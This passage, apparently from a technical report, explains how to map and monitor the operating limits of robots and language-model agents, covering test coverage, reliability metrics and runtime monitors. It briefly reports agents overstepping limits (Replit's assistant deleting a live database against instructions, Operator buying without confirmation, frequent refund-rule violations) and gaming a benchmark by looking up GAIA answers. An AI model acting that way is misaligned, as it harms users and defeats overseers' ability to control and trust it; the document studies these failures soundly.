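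EASA nevertheless expects test data to cover the whole operational design domain as completely as necessary. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a way to attempt this. Engineers first merge related attributes, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. They then remove combinations that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety, and divide what remains into ranges called bins, using narrower bins where the danger is greater. Finally, they list the combinations of bins that contain no test and run new tests until every combination has at least one.

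Stefani and colleagues tried their method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has only five variables, but the initial bins for four of them give about 6.1 million combinations. Many of these physically cannot lead to a collision. For example, two aircraft seconds from their closest approach can collide only if they are close in altitude. Stefani and colleagues report that their method shrank the set of combinations by roughly 60% without dropping any relevant to safety.

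That saving is useful, but adding one attribute with three levels would more than cancel it. For a long list of attributes, merging them could help more than any other step, but the VerticalCAS trial didn't do this because its list was so short. The method also counts a combination as covered after one data point, which can't establish a success rate of 98%. Stefani and colleagues say coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but doesn't guarantee it.

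Other strategies accept that most combinations will go untested and choose the sample carefully:

- *Pairwise testing* includes every combination of levels for every two attributes. For ten attributes with five levels, a few dozen test conditions are enough. It would include rain with darkness, but could miss a failure that needs rain, darkness and a dirty lens together.
- *Latin hypercube sampling* divides each attribute into as many slices as there are tests and uses each slice once. This spreads a small number of tests across the full range of every attribute.
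- *Sampling by expected use* tests conditions as often as they will occur. It gives a good estimate of average performance, but might include no smoke at all.

For the inspection robot, a sensible plan would combine pairwise testing with extra trials in the conditions that could do the most harm, even if those conditions are rare. The plant can still estimate average performance by weighting each result by how often its condition occurs. But weighting cannot account for the robot's performance in smoke if no trial included smoke.

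### Why language-model agents resist this method

Most of this works because a robot's conditions can be measured on a scale. If the robot reads gauges well in rain of 4 millimetres an hour and in rain of 6, it will probably manage at 5. Tasks for a general-purpose language-model agent have no such scale. Suppose a company asks its agent to delete duplicate files, and then to delete duplicates except those the lawyers may need. The requests differ by a few words, but the second depends on knowing about a lawsuit that isn't mentioned in any file, so success on one is weak evidence of success on the other.

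Nobody can list an agent's tasks in advance, because users invent them as they go. Its surroundings are just as hard to predict, since a web page or a file written by a stranger can change what it has to deal with. Its abilities are also uneven in ways people don't expect. An agent may write a difficult program correctly and then save it in the wrong folder.

The standard methods are inadequate for office tasks. Stefani and colleagues exclude attributes that are pure categories with no natural order, and types of office task are such categories. EASA notes that some parameters, especially for complex inputs such as images, will have to be defined by their meaning, which makes the limits harder to measure.

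Developers of general-purpose models usually declare other things instead, such as the kinds of input a model accepts, how much text it can take at once, the date at which its training data end, its scores on standard tests and the uses they forbid. They often add a general warning that the model can make mistakes. The EU's AI Act has required much of this documentation for new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must generally document the tasks a model is intended for and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, but the Act doesn't require them to declare a range with measurable limits.

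None of these declarations can replace a declared operating range. A list of forbidden uses shows what the developer permits, and the model may do many of those things badly. A test score is an average over tasks that somebody else chose, so the company can't tell from a score of 90% whether filing its contracts falls in the other 10%.

The company can simplify the problem by narrowing the agent's job. It could restrict the agent to one shared drive, three file types and four permitted actions, with no web access. The number of files, the depth of the folders and the share of damaged files then become attributes with limits, and testers can map success against them. The wording of requests will still vary, so testers should collect real requests from staff instead of writing them all themselves. The drawback is that the agent is no longer general-purpose.

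### When the boundary moves

A map of a machine's limits describes one version of the machine in one set of surroundings. Suppose the new robot reads gauges well enough down to a visibility of 8 metres, and its makers declare a limit of 10. After two years, dust has scratched the lens, and the robot needs at least 11 metres of visibility. The declared limit is still 10, so the robot can no longer read gauges well enough between 10 and 11 metres, even though those conditions are within its declared range.

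Changes in its surroundings can do the same to a machine in perfect condition. The plant might replace its old lamps with LEDs that flicker on camera, or buy gauges with a different dial. When the conditions in use gradually move away from those in the training data, EASA calls it *model drift* and recommends checking recorded data for signs of it.

Software updates can move the boundary in either direction, and one that improves readings in haze may make them worse in glare. Performance should be measured again even after a fix for a known weakness. Waymo's cars had already driven into construction zones on 18 May 2026, KQED reports, and the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June to prevent a recurrence. The November incursions came after those corrections. The fix may have been faulty, or the closure near Burlingame may have differed from the ones the engineers had prepared for.

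A language-model agent, or the tools it uses, can also change without users noticing. A developer may replace the model behind a service without renaming the service, or the maker of a connected tool may rearrange its menus. A company that depends on the agent should therefore lock the model version where the developer allows it, and log every change to the tools.

Repeating the whole mapping exercise after every change would be too expensive. Instead, the robot's makers can keep a fixed set of trials close to the boundary, where a small loss of performance shows up first, and rerun them after each update, repair or change to the plant. They should also rerun them on a schedule, because damage such as a scratched lens can go unnoticed. If the results fall below 98%, the plant should tighten the declared limit at once and find the cause afterwards.

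## Measuring steadiness and the prediction of failure

When the plant reruns its fixed trials, it gets a new average to compare with 98%. That average doesn't show whether the robot misreads the same two gauges every day or a different two each time. If it's always the same two, the supervisor can send someone to read them, but if they change, someone has to check every gauge.

### What average success hides

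The difference is clearest in software agents, because testers can easily repeat a task many times. Suppose a company repeatedly tries two agents on the same ten filing tasks, and both succeed 80% of the time. The *steady* agent always completes the same eight tasks and never completes the other two, while the *erratic* agent completes each of the ten in four out of five attempts.

Staff soon learn which two tasks the steady agent can't do and do those themselves. With the erratic agent, they have to check every result, because a task that worked on Monday may fail on Tuesday. If they pick a task at random and run it on five mornings, the steady agent has an 80% chance of getting it right every time. The erratic agent's chance is 0.8⁵, or 33%, if its failures are independent.

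Developers often report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. With five attempts, the erratic agent scores 99.97%. The stricter *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, which is 33% for the same agent. The steady agent scores 80% on both. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test every attempt and keep one that works, but someone who has to rely on each run needs pass^k.

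### Measuring consistency

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve measures for language-model agents, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. They looked for what aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and process control have in common, and grouped the measures under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

For outcome consistency, testers run each task several times and work out its success rate, *p*:

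outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. The steady agent therefore gets 1.0 and the erratic agent 0.36. An agent that failed every task every time would also get 1.0, so the score is of little use without the agent's accuracy.

An erratic agent looks steadier than it is when testers run each task only a few times. It will sometimes succeed in all five runs of a task by luck, which gives that task a score of 1. With five runs per task, its expected score is 0.49, rather than the 0.36 it would approach over many runs. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.20. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online dashboard, the formula is meant to describe the observed runs, not to estimate the results of further runs.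 That is a reasonable choice, but a buyer shouldn't compare the score of an agent tested five times with that of one tested fifty times.

Older figures also need care because the team's first formula mistakenly gave a score of 0 to any task with mixed results. The 30% to 75% range that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in *New Paper*, their post announcing the work, predates the correction.

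An agent can also reach the same result by different routes, which makes it harder for a person watching to notice that something has gone wrong. Rabanser and colleagues compare each pair of runs by the mix of actions and by their order:

mix consistency = 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence between two runs

order consistency = 1 − average (edit distance ÷ number of actions in the longer run)

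The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when two runs use the same types of action in the same proportions and 1 when they have no action in common. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. If an agent searches, reads, edits and checks in one run, then searches, edits, reads and checks in the next, the divergence is 0 and the mix of actions scores 1.0. Matching the two sequences takes two substitutions in four steps, so the order scores 0.5.

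The last consistency measure covers resources such as time, money and the number of calls to tools:

resource consistency = exp(−average of standard deviation ÷ mean)

If the resources used on a task typically vary by half their average, the resource score is 0.61. Rabanser and colleagues calculate this score only from successful runs, because an agent that gives up early would otherwise seem to use resources unpredictably. The overall consistency score is the average of the outcome, path and resource scores, where the path score is the average of the mix and order scores.

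### Measuring robustness

All three robustness measures use the same formula:

robustness = accuracy after a change ÷ accuracy before it, with a maximum of 1

In the *fault* version, testers make tools time out or return errors. In the *environment* version, they rename data fields or change the date format. In the *rewording* version, they give the same instruction in different words. The score is the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its original accuracy, so an agent whose accuracy falls from 70% to 63% scores 0.9.

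This ratio works less well for very accurate machines because it can understate a large rise in errors. The inspection robot read 99.5% of gauges correctly on dry days and 92.0% on rainy nights, which gives a robustness of 0.92, even though errors rose from 5 per 1,000 readings to 80. For a machine like this, testers should compare error rates instead.

### Measuring the prediction of failure

Rabanser and colleagues use three measures of how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. For calibration, testers sort the tasks into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its actual success rate:

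calibration = 1 − Σ (share of tasks in the bin × |success rate − average confidence|)

For discrimination, they take every possible pair of one success and one failure:

discrimination = share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence

By the usual convention, a tie counts as half, so guessing scores 0.5. Statisticians know this measure as the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The *Brier score* depends on both properties. It compares each confidence with the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

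Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

Statisticians usually leave off the "1 −", so that lower is better. In the version here, higher is better.

The three can give conflicting results. Suppose two agents each complete eight tasks out of ten. One reports 80% confidence on every task. The other reports 60% on the tasks it completes and 40% on the tasks it fails.

| | Reports 80% every time | Reports 60% or 40% |
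|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 8 successes | 80% | 60% |
| Confidence on the 2 failures | 80% | 40% |
| Calibration | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The agent that always reports 80% is perfectly calibrated, but like an inspection robot that is "98% sure" of every reading, it doesn't help staff find failures. The other agent's figures are wrong by 40 percentage points on every task, yet it is far more useful to a human partner, because staff could recheck everything below 50% and catch both failures without rechecking any successes. Once testers have enough results, they can also correct its figures by learning that "60%" means success. No correction could make the first agent's scores distinguish successes from failures, because every task has the same score.

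Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score alone as their overall measure of predictability, so the two agents would tie because their Brier scores are equal. The score also rises with accuracy even if the agent learns nothing about its own failures. For example, an agent that always reports its true average success rate scores 0.75 when it succeeds half the time and 0.95 when it succeeds 95% of the time.

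A calibration score also doesn't show the direction of the error, so an agent that is 20 points too confident gets the same score as one that is 20 points too cautious. Testers should report the direction along with the score, because overconfidence leads to missed warnings and excessive caution leads to false ones.

### Measuring violations

An agent can also break a rule while doing its job, for example by refunding more than a customer paid. Rabanser and colleagues measure how often this happens and how bad it is:

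compliance = share of tasks with no violation

harm score = 1 − average severity of the tasks with a violation

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

A violation has a severity of 0.25 if it is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high, and a task with several violations is given the severity of the worst one. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, the model, released in 2024, had a compliance of 0.359 in simulated airline customer service, meaning it broke a rule in 64% of tasks. Its harm score was 0.300, meaning the average severity in those tasks was 0.70. Its safety score was therefore 1 − 0.641 × 0.700, or 0.55. Princeton gives GPT-5.2, from late 2025, a safety score of 0.97 on the same tasks.

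Most of that improvement came from breaking rules less often. GPT-5.2 broke them in about 5% of tasks, but its violations still had an average severity of 0.625, between medium and high.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an agent could behave well 99% of the time, do catastrophic harm in the other 1%, and still have a good average. They want users to treat safety as a separate condition that an agent must meet. The same reasoning applies when a builder's agent scores well on robustness but badly on discrimination, since a good average doesn't make up for missing warnings.

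### What 15 models scored

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks, GAIA and Tau-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require steps such as browsing the web, opening files and running code, and each has one correct answer. Tau-bench simulates customers who want to book, change or cancel flights, and an agent succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the right state. The team used 26 of Tau-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

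Each agent ran every task five times. The testers set the temperature, which controls random variation in a model's output, to zero for models that allowed it. Results still varied, partly because busy servers can carry out calculations in a different order, which can change the rounding. The testers also wrote five rewordings of each task, injected faults into 20% of tool calls and altered the format of data and tools. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

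Princeton's *Benchmark* page gives the exact GAIA scores. Six of the 15 models show the main patterns:

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Faults | Rewording | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
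| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

Outcome consistency on GAIA stayed modest, ranging from 0.58 to 0.84 across all 15 models. With five runs, a task with mixed results can score only 0.04 or 0.36, so GPT-5.5's average of 0.60 means that between 42% and 62% of its tasks succeeded on some runs and failed on others. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the share was between 17% and 25%. Claude 3 Haiku had the same consistency score as Gemini because it failed consistently.

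GPT-5.5 was much steadier on the customer service tasks in tau-bench than on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page gives it an overall consistency of 0.84 on tau-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. Tau-bench limits an agent to a small set of tools, whereas an agent may need any page on the web to answer a GAIA question. A company can't assume that an agent that is steady at one job will be steady at another.

The agents also repeated their mix of actions more closely than the order of those actions, which Rabanser and colleagues take as a sign of unstable planning. Part of the gap follows from the measures, since any two runs with the same order of actions also have the same mix, but not the reverse.

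Robustness to faults was near its maximum. On GAIA, all of the 15 models except GPT-5.2 scored at least 0.95. The models were less robust to rewording, with scores from 0.66 to 1.00. Newer models mostly did better, but even Gemini 3.5 Flash lost about an eighth of its accuracy. Most of the leading models lost little on tau-bench, where a misunderstood request still leads to one of a few possible actions. On GAIA, a misunderstood request can start the agent on the wrong search and spoil every later step.

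Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did best overall. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. On tau-bench, the agents remained badly overconfident.

Discrimination on GAIA did not improve. Accuracy rose from 46.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, released 13 months later, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model had the highest accuracy of the 15 models and the lowest discrimination. Given one success and one failure, its confidence was higher for the success only slightly more often than chance.

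Failures may become harder to spot as models improve. If a model now solves every question on which it used to get obviously stuck, its remaining failures are the ones that already looked like successes. That would explain the fall without any loss of ability, but a partner who depends on the warning would still be less able to rely on it.

The Brier scores show much the same pattern. By the published figures, 12 of the 15 models scored lower on GAIA than they would have by reporting their own average success rate every time. GPT-5.2 about matched that baseline, and only two models beat it. Falling short of it is a poor result, because a report that never changes is useless as a warning.

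Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Models that reason at length before acting were generally more reliable, though their reliability grew less than their accuracy. Costs became less predictable on harder GAIA questions. In customer service, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

When the team removed the faulty tau-bench tasks, predictability scores rose for almost every agent, because a wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident. A company that tests an agent on its own tasks should therefore check its answer key first.

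### Has reliability really lagged?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy produced only small gains in reliability. On Princeton's dashboard, which averages the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87.

Those ranges aren't directly comparable. Claude 3 Haiku failed 87% of GAIA questions but still scored 0.69 for reliability there, partly because it failed consistently and had little accuracy to lose in the fault test. Later models could improve on that score by at most 0.31, so the overall score exaggerates the lag. The separate scores are better evidence, and those for outcome consistency and discrimination do support the claim on GAIA.

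Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that although reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, its progress may not be slow. They point out that a linear trend would bring agents to perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt the trend will stay linear, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

As of late November 2026, the dashboard had no models newer than those in the paper, and the team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. The dashboard's scores are therefore for models that their makers have since replaced. Anyone choosing an agent now should run these measures on the current version, using tasks from their own work.

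### How hard were the tests?

Rabanser and colleagues say their changes cover only part of what agents meet in practice. Their published code also suggests that faults reached the agent less often than the "20%" figure implies. When a call hits a fault, the software around the agent retries it up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, so all three retries fail only about one time in ten. If the code ran as printed, about 2% of calls returned a fault to the agent, which would help explain why almost every model scored near 1. A builder who wants to test recovery would need to let the faults reach the agent.

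A different weakness is that some rewordings may make a task easier, so the average could understate how much others hurt performance. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published rewording names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work them out.

The study also used only one agent design for each benchmark. The same model with different tools, instructions or retry rules might score differently. On tau-bench, a single task accounts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy, so small differences between models mean little. GPT-4o's judgments of violations may contain mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero removes variation that many agents have in use, so the results could make them look steadier than they are.

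The Princeton team reports that agents could find GAIA's answers in a file in their working directory or on websites that host copies of the test. The team blocked access to both before producing the final scores. An agent that looks up the answers will seem accurate and steady, so testers should read the logs as well as the results.

For a human partner, the study's most important limitation is that the agents rated their confidence only after they had finished. Even an accurate low rating comes too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a folder. The study also does not show whether an agent that doubts itself will stop or ask for help.

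Rabanser and colleagues argue that applying their measures before release could have revealed the weaknesses behind several well-known failures. In one, an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. In another, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The link between the measures and these failures is plausible, but the researchers drew it after the failures happened and didn't test the systems involved. A severity score can reveal a tendency to delete databases only if the agent is able to delete one during the test.

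### Two objections

Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, as the steady and erratic agents do, so reliability needs separate measures. Some people argue that a sufficiently capable model makes these measures unnecessary, because a model that is always right is also always consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but say that current models are far from it on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests.

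The objection has some force well before accuracy reaches 100%. An agent with an average accuracy of *a* has an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. Accuracy can also rise quickly. GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many GAIA questions as GPT-5.2, which came out less than five months earlier.

The errors that remain at 99% accuracy depend on the job. An agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day would still get ten wrong, and without good discrimination nobody would know which ten. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of failures stops mattering, but they don't explain how they got those figures. A builder can get a better figure by multiplying the number of tasks by the error rate and the cost of an error.

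They would demand less of an agent whose work a person reviews, such as a coding assistant. That is sensible only if the person actually reviews the work. A programmer who has watched an assistant succeed 99 times may not look closely at the hundredth result.

The other objection is that people don't always want consistency. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can leave out or reinterpret any measure that conflicts with their purpose.

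That answer is enough for the path measures. For outcome consistency, the conflict mostly disappears because the formula counts only success and failure, so variety lowers the score only when some results are bad. For example, a brainstorming tool that offers ten new and useful ideas on every run succeeds every time and scores 1.0.

### Failures per mile and per hour

Engineers who work on physical machines usually count failures over time. In their field, reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. If the inspection robot gets stuck once every 500 hours on average, and the risk is the same in every hour, then:

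probability of no failure in *t* hours = exp(−*t* ÷ 500)

For a week of 168 hours, that comes to 71%. The risk may not stay constant, because wheels wear out and software changes.

Rabanser and colleagues explain why this definition is hard to apply to language-model agents. An agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way, so it isn't obvious what counts as a failure, and nobody can fix its tasks and conditions in advance. The researchers offer their measures for use while the field works out those definitions.

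Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, keep closer to the traditional approach. They accept a claim of reliability only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. They also insist on recording *exposure*, which is how much the system has been used. This might be measured in miles for a car, and in hours of work or tool calls for an agent. Ten failures could be a good record over a million tool calls or a terrible one over a hundred.

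Their review adds two groups of measures that matter to human partners. *Recoverability* covers how quickly people or software detect a failure and whether they can reverse it. Two agents with the same success rate may differ greatly in recoverability if one moves unwanted files to a recycle bin and the other erases them. *Governability* covers whether people can audit and limit what the system does.

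Pan and colleagues would also count a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning as a failure. This would catch lucky guesses, which may not repeat. But they note that the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer, which makes the rule difficult to apply. They also warn against multiplying the failure rates of separate agents. If two agents each miss 10% of errors and one checks the other's work, together they would miss 1% only if their mistakes were unrelated, and copies of the same model tend to fail on the same tasks.

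Driverless cars show what exposure adds. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 *disengagements*, in which test cars in California left autonomous mode, between December 2017 and November 2019. The cars belonged to Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. For each company, the researchers fitted this model:

expected disengagements in a month = miles driven × exp(*a* + *b* × month)

A negative *b* means the cars disengaged less often per mile over time. For Waymo, *b* was −0.021, or about 2% fewer disengagements per mile each month. The simplest version of the model assumes that monthly counts vary only as much as chance would make them. Waymo's varied about twice as much, perhaps because events came in clusters. When Pan and colleagues allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish Waymo's improvement from zero. Cruise and Pony AI still showed an improvement, and Zoox showed no clear change.

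These figures are old and are a poor guide to how the companies compare today. They are more useful as a warning against relying on raw counts of disengagements, because a company that doubled its mileage would probably report more of them even if its cars had improved.

Disengagements are also an awkward measure for a machine that has to warn people. The count goes up by one whether the car recognises a junction it can't handle and hands over in good time or the safety driver has to grab the wheel. Elsewhere, Pan and colleagues say that an AI system which notices its own limits and passes the task to a person has behaved reliably. By that standard, testers would have to count timely handovers separately from missed warnings. Otherwise a maker could improve its record by making the car hand over less often.

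For robots that have to find their way somewhere, researchers often measure *success weighted by path length*. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, give the formula:

SPL = average of (success × shortest route ÷ longer of the shortest and actual routes)

A failed trip scores 0, and a successful trip scores the shortest distance to the goal divided by the distance driven. If the inspection robot drives 50 metres to reach a gauge 40 metres away, that trip scores 0.8. The measure rewards efficiency, but it combines long routes and failed trips, which a supervisor needs to tell apart. A robot that always arrives by a route twice as long as necessary averages 0.5, and so does one that takes the shortest route but fails half the time.

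### Average performance and the worst condition

Failures per mile and success weighted by path length are both averages, so they can hide a dangerous condition. Suppose the inspection robot takes half its yard readings on dry days, 35% on dry nights, 10% on rainy days and 5% on rainy nights. With the accuracies measured earlier, it gets 99.0% of readings right overall, which meets the plant's requirement of 98%, even though it gets only 92.0% right on rainy nights.

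The plant can use the average to estimate how many wrong readings to expect in a year and to decide whether the robot is worth its cost. The supervisor can use accuracy in the worst condition to decide when not to rely on the robot. The average can improve even as the robot gets more dangerous. If engineers raised accuracy on dry days to 99.9% but let accuracy on rainy nights fall to 90%, overall accuracy would rise to 99.1%.

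Pan and colleagues describe *accelerated testing*, in which engineers deliberately create rare conditions. They can run the system through far more tasks than usual, feed it damaged or misleading inputs, or change its surroundings. The inspection robot, for example, could patrol continuously, receive blurred images or enter a test corridor full of smoke. To estimate the plant's failure rate from such a test, engineers need to weight each condition by how often it occurs there, which is hard to know for something like a fire.

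The lowest score in a long list is also partly the result of bad luck. Suppose a robot has a true accuracy of 98% in each of ten conditions, and testers take 100 readings per condition. The lowest score will typically be about 96%. Testers should therefore repeat the trials in the condition that looks worst before they remove it from the declared range. They should also repeat any condition that only just passed, because good luck is as likely as bad, and a condition that passes by luck stays in the range with nobody watching it.

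## How robots and perception systems detect their limits

A robot that passed its tests in some condition by luck may fail in that condition months later, when no tester is there to see it. The robot therefore needs *runtime monitoring*, software that checks for signs of trouble while the robot works. A monitor can compare the robot's surroundings with its declared operating range, its sensor data with its training data, its situation with its designers' assumptions, or its progress with a simulation of the task.

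### Checking conditions against the declared range

A *range monitor* needs a sensor for every limit in the declared range. On the inspection robot, a smoke meter checks the 10-metre visibility limit, a light sensor checks the 50-lux limit at the gauge, and a timer measures gaps in the radio link. The software continuously compares each measurement with its limit and raises an alarm if a measurement falls outside the limit or a sensor stops sending data.

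Designers have to allow for sensor error. If the smoke meter can be wrong by 2 metres either way, a reading of 11 metres could mean visibility is only 9. To be safe, the monitor should raise the alarm at a reading of 12, although visibility will sometimes really be 14.

A range monitor can catch any listed condition that a sensor can measure, and it gives the supervisor a specific reason, such as "visibility 9 metres". But it misses failures that happen inside the declared range, such as those caused by glare off a wet floor.

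Software can also learn from data which conditions affect a system's performance. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes such a monitor, built at the defence company BAE Systems, for a neural network that estimates how far a simulated car is from obstacles. The team generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. A second model then learned which conditions went with good or bad estimates, so it could predict, for example, that the network's distance estimates would be poor in the dark.

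This monitor also groups the patterns of activity inside the network. The network is probably handling a dark image wrongly if it processes the image with a pattern that normally appears only in sunshine. The monitor therefore approximates the competence boundary more closely than a list of declared limits would. But Planer and Sierchio measured the network's competence on its training data, where networks usually do better than on new images, and the monitor can learn only about simulated conditions.

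### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A *novelty detector* looks for inputs unlike the training data, so nobody has to list the possible problems in advance. A common design works as follows:

1. Engineers run the training images through a neural network and record its *features* for each one, a list of numbers that summarises the image.
2. For each new image, the software measures the distance between its features and those of the most similar training images.
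3. Engineers choose a threshold using familiar images that they kept out of training. They might set it so that only 1% of those images exceed it.
4. During use, the software flags any image whose distance is above the threshold.

This method may flag smoke if the training images contained none, and it may also flag a cracked lens or a forklift. It can fail if the features don't capture the relevant difference. For example, a network trained to find dials may have learned to ignore slight haze, so its features could barely change as haze makes the needle harder to see.

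Another design uses a model that estimates how probable each image is and flags the improbable ones. This can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of image they had trained on.

Even a perfect novelty detector would miss some failures, because unfamiliar inputs are not always the ones that cause errors. Suppose the inspection robot takes 1,000 readings in a month, with these invented results:

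| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar image** | 940 | 10 |
| **Unfamiliar image** | 35 | 15 |

The detector flags all 50 unfamiliar images. It catches 15 of the 25 errors, but 35 of its 50 warnings are false. Some of the false warnings might come from a repainted wall behind a gauge that the robot still reads correctly. The ten errors it misses might come from wet-floor glare, which the robot never learned to handle even though it appeared in hundreds of training images.

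### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* is a way to set thresholds and error margins with a statistical guarantee. It works with any model, even one whose confidence scores are badly wrong. Suppose the makers want the robot to report a range that contains the true pressure at least 90% of the time:

1. They collect 99 readings that played no part in training and compare each with the true pressure.
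2. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. They take the 90th. With *n* readings and a permitted miss rate of *α*, the position is (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up.
4. If the 90th error is 0.3 bar, the robot reports every new reading as its estimate plus or minus 0.3 bar.

If the next reading comes from the same mix of conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest old error. Statisticians call this assumption *exchangeability*, meaning that the 100 readings were equally likely to come in any order.

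The guarantee is an average over all conditions. If 95% of readings come from clear air and 5% from smoke, the robot's ranges could contain the true pressure 94% of the time in clear air and only 14% of the time in smoke. The average would still be 90%. During a fire, every reading comes from smoke, so exchangeability no longer holds and the success rate drops to 14%, but the robot would still report plus or minus 0.3 bar.

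Engineers can reduce this problem, but each remedy needs information that may be hard to get. They can set a separate margin for smoke if they have enough readings taken in smoke and the robot can recognise smoke. They can also have the software widen the margin after each miss. That can restore the success rate over a long period, but somebody has to supply the true pressures, and the first readings in the fire will still be wrong.

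The usual guarantee for a novelty detector covers only false warnings. Engineers who set the threshold using familiar images can limit how often the detector flags such images, but they don't learn how many failures it misses. To limit missed warnings to 1 in 100, they would need to set the threshold using at least 99 recorded failures, and future failures would have to resemble those. If a robot gets stuck once a year, collecting that many would take 99 years, so engineers would have to cause most of the failures on purpose.

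### Tracking the designers' assumptions

All robot software relies on assumptions, for example that the lens is clean or that the wheels don't slip. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers write these assumptions down and build a small program, called a checker, for each one.

They tried this with a simulated robot that used an overhead camera to find its way through a maze to a charger. One program drew a map, another planned a path and a third drove the wheels. The mapping program assumed, for example, that the image had little noise and that nothing else in the maze was the same colour as the robot. The planner assumed that obstacles stayed still, and the driving program assumed that the robot moved straight and at the expected speed. Other checkers monitored results, such as whether the map stayed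 consistent and whether the robot was getting closer to the charger.

The robot turned the checkers' results into a prediction:

1. Each checker repeatedly returned "true" or "false". The software averaged this with earlier results, giving the newest one a weight of 70%.
2. The robot estimated its total time as if nothing were wrong. It added the time already spent, 4 seconds for each straight segment left in its path, and 1.2 times the remaining distance divided by its top speed.
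3. It searched its records of past runs for the 15 moments most like the present one, judging by the checkers' results, its average speed and its progress so far.
4. For each of those moments, it divided the time the run had actually taken by the estimate made at that moment. It then multiplied its current estimate by each ratio to get 15 possible finishing times.
5. It worked out the chance of success from how many of those times were within the limit, with closer matches counting for more.

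Suppose the robot has been driving for 10 seconds and has five segments left, totalling 30 metres, with a top speed of 3 metres per second. Its estimate is 10 + 20 + 12 = 42 seconds. To meet a limit of 60 seconds, it can take at most 1.43 times as long as the estimate. If 6 of the 15 past runs stayed within that ratio and all 15 match equally well, its chance of success is 40%.

Gautam and colleagues ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes, varying the camera's noise and distortion and the wheels' speed and drift. The more violations the checkers detected per unit of time, the longer the robot took, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.89. The robot used its records from two mazes to predict its success in the other two. Early in a run, the checkers separated successes from failures better than a predictor that used only speed and progress, but combining the checkers with that predictor worked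 best overall.

But the new mazes had the same kinds of fault as the old ones, so the experiment shows that the method can work with a new layout but not whether it can work with a new kind of fault.

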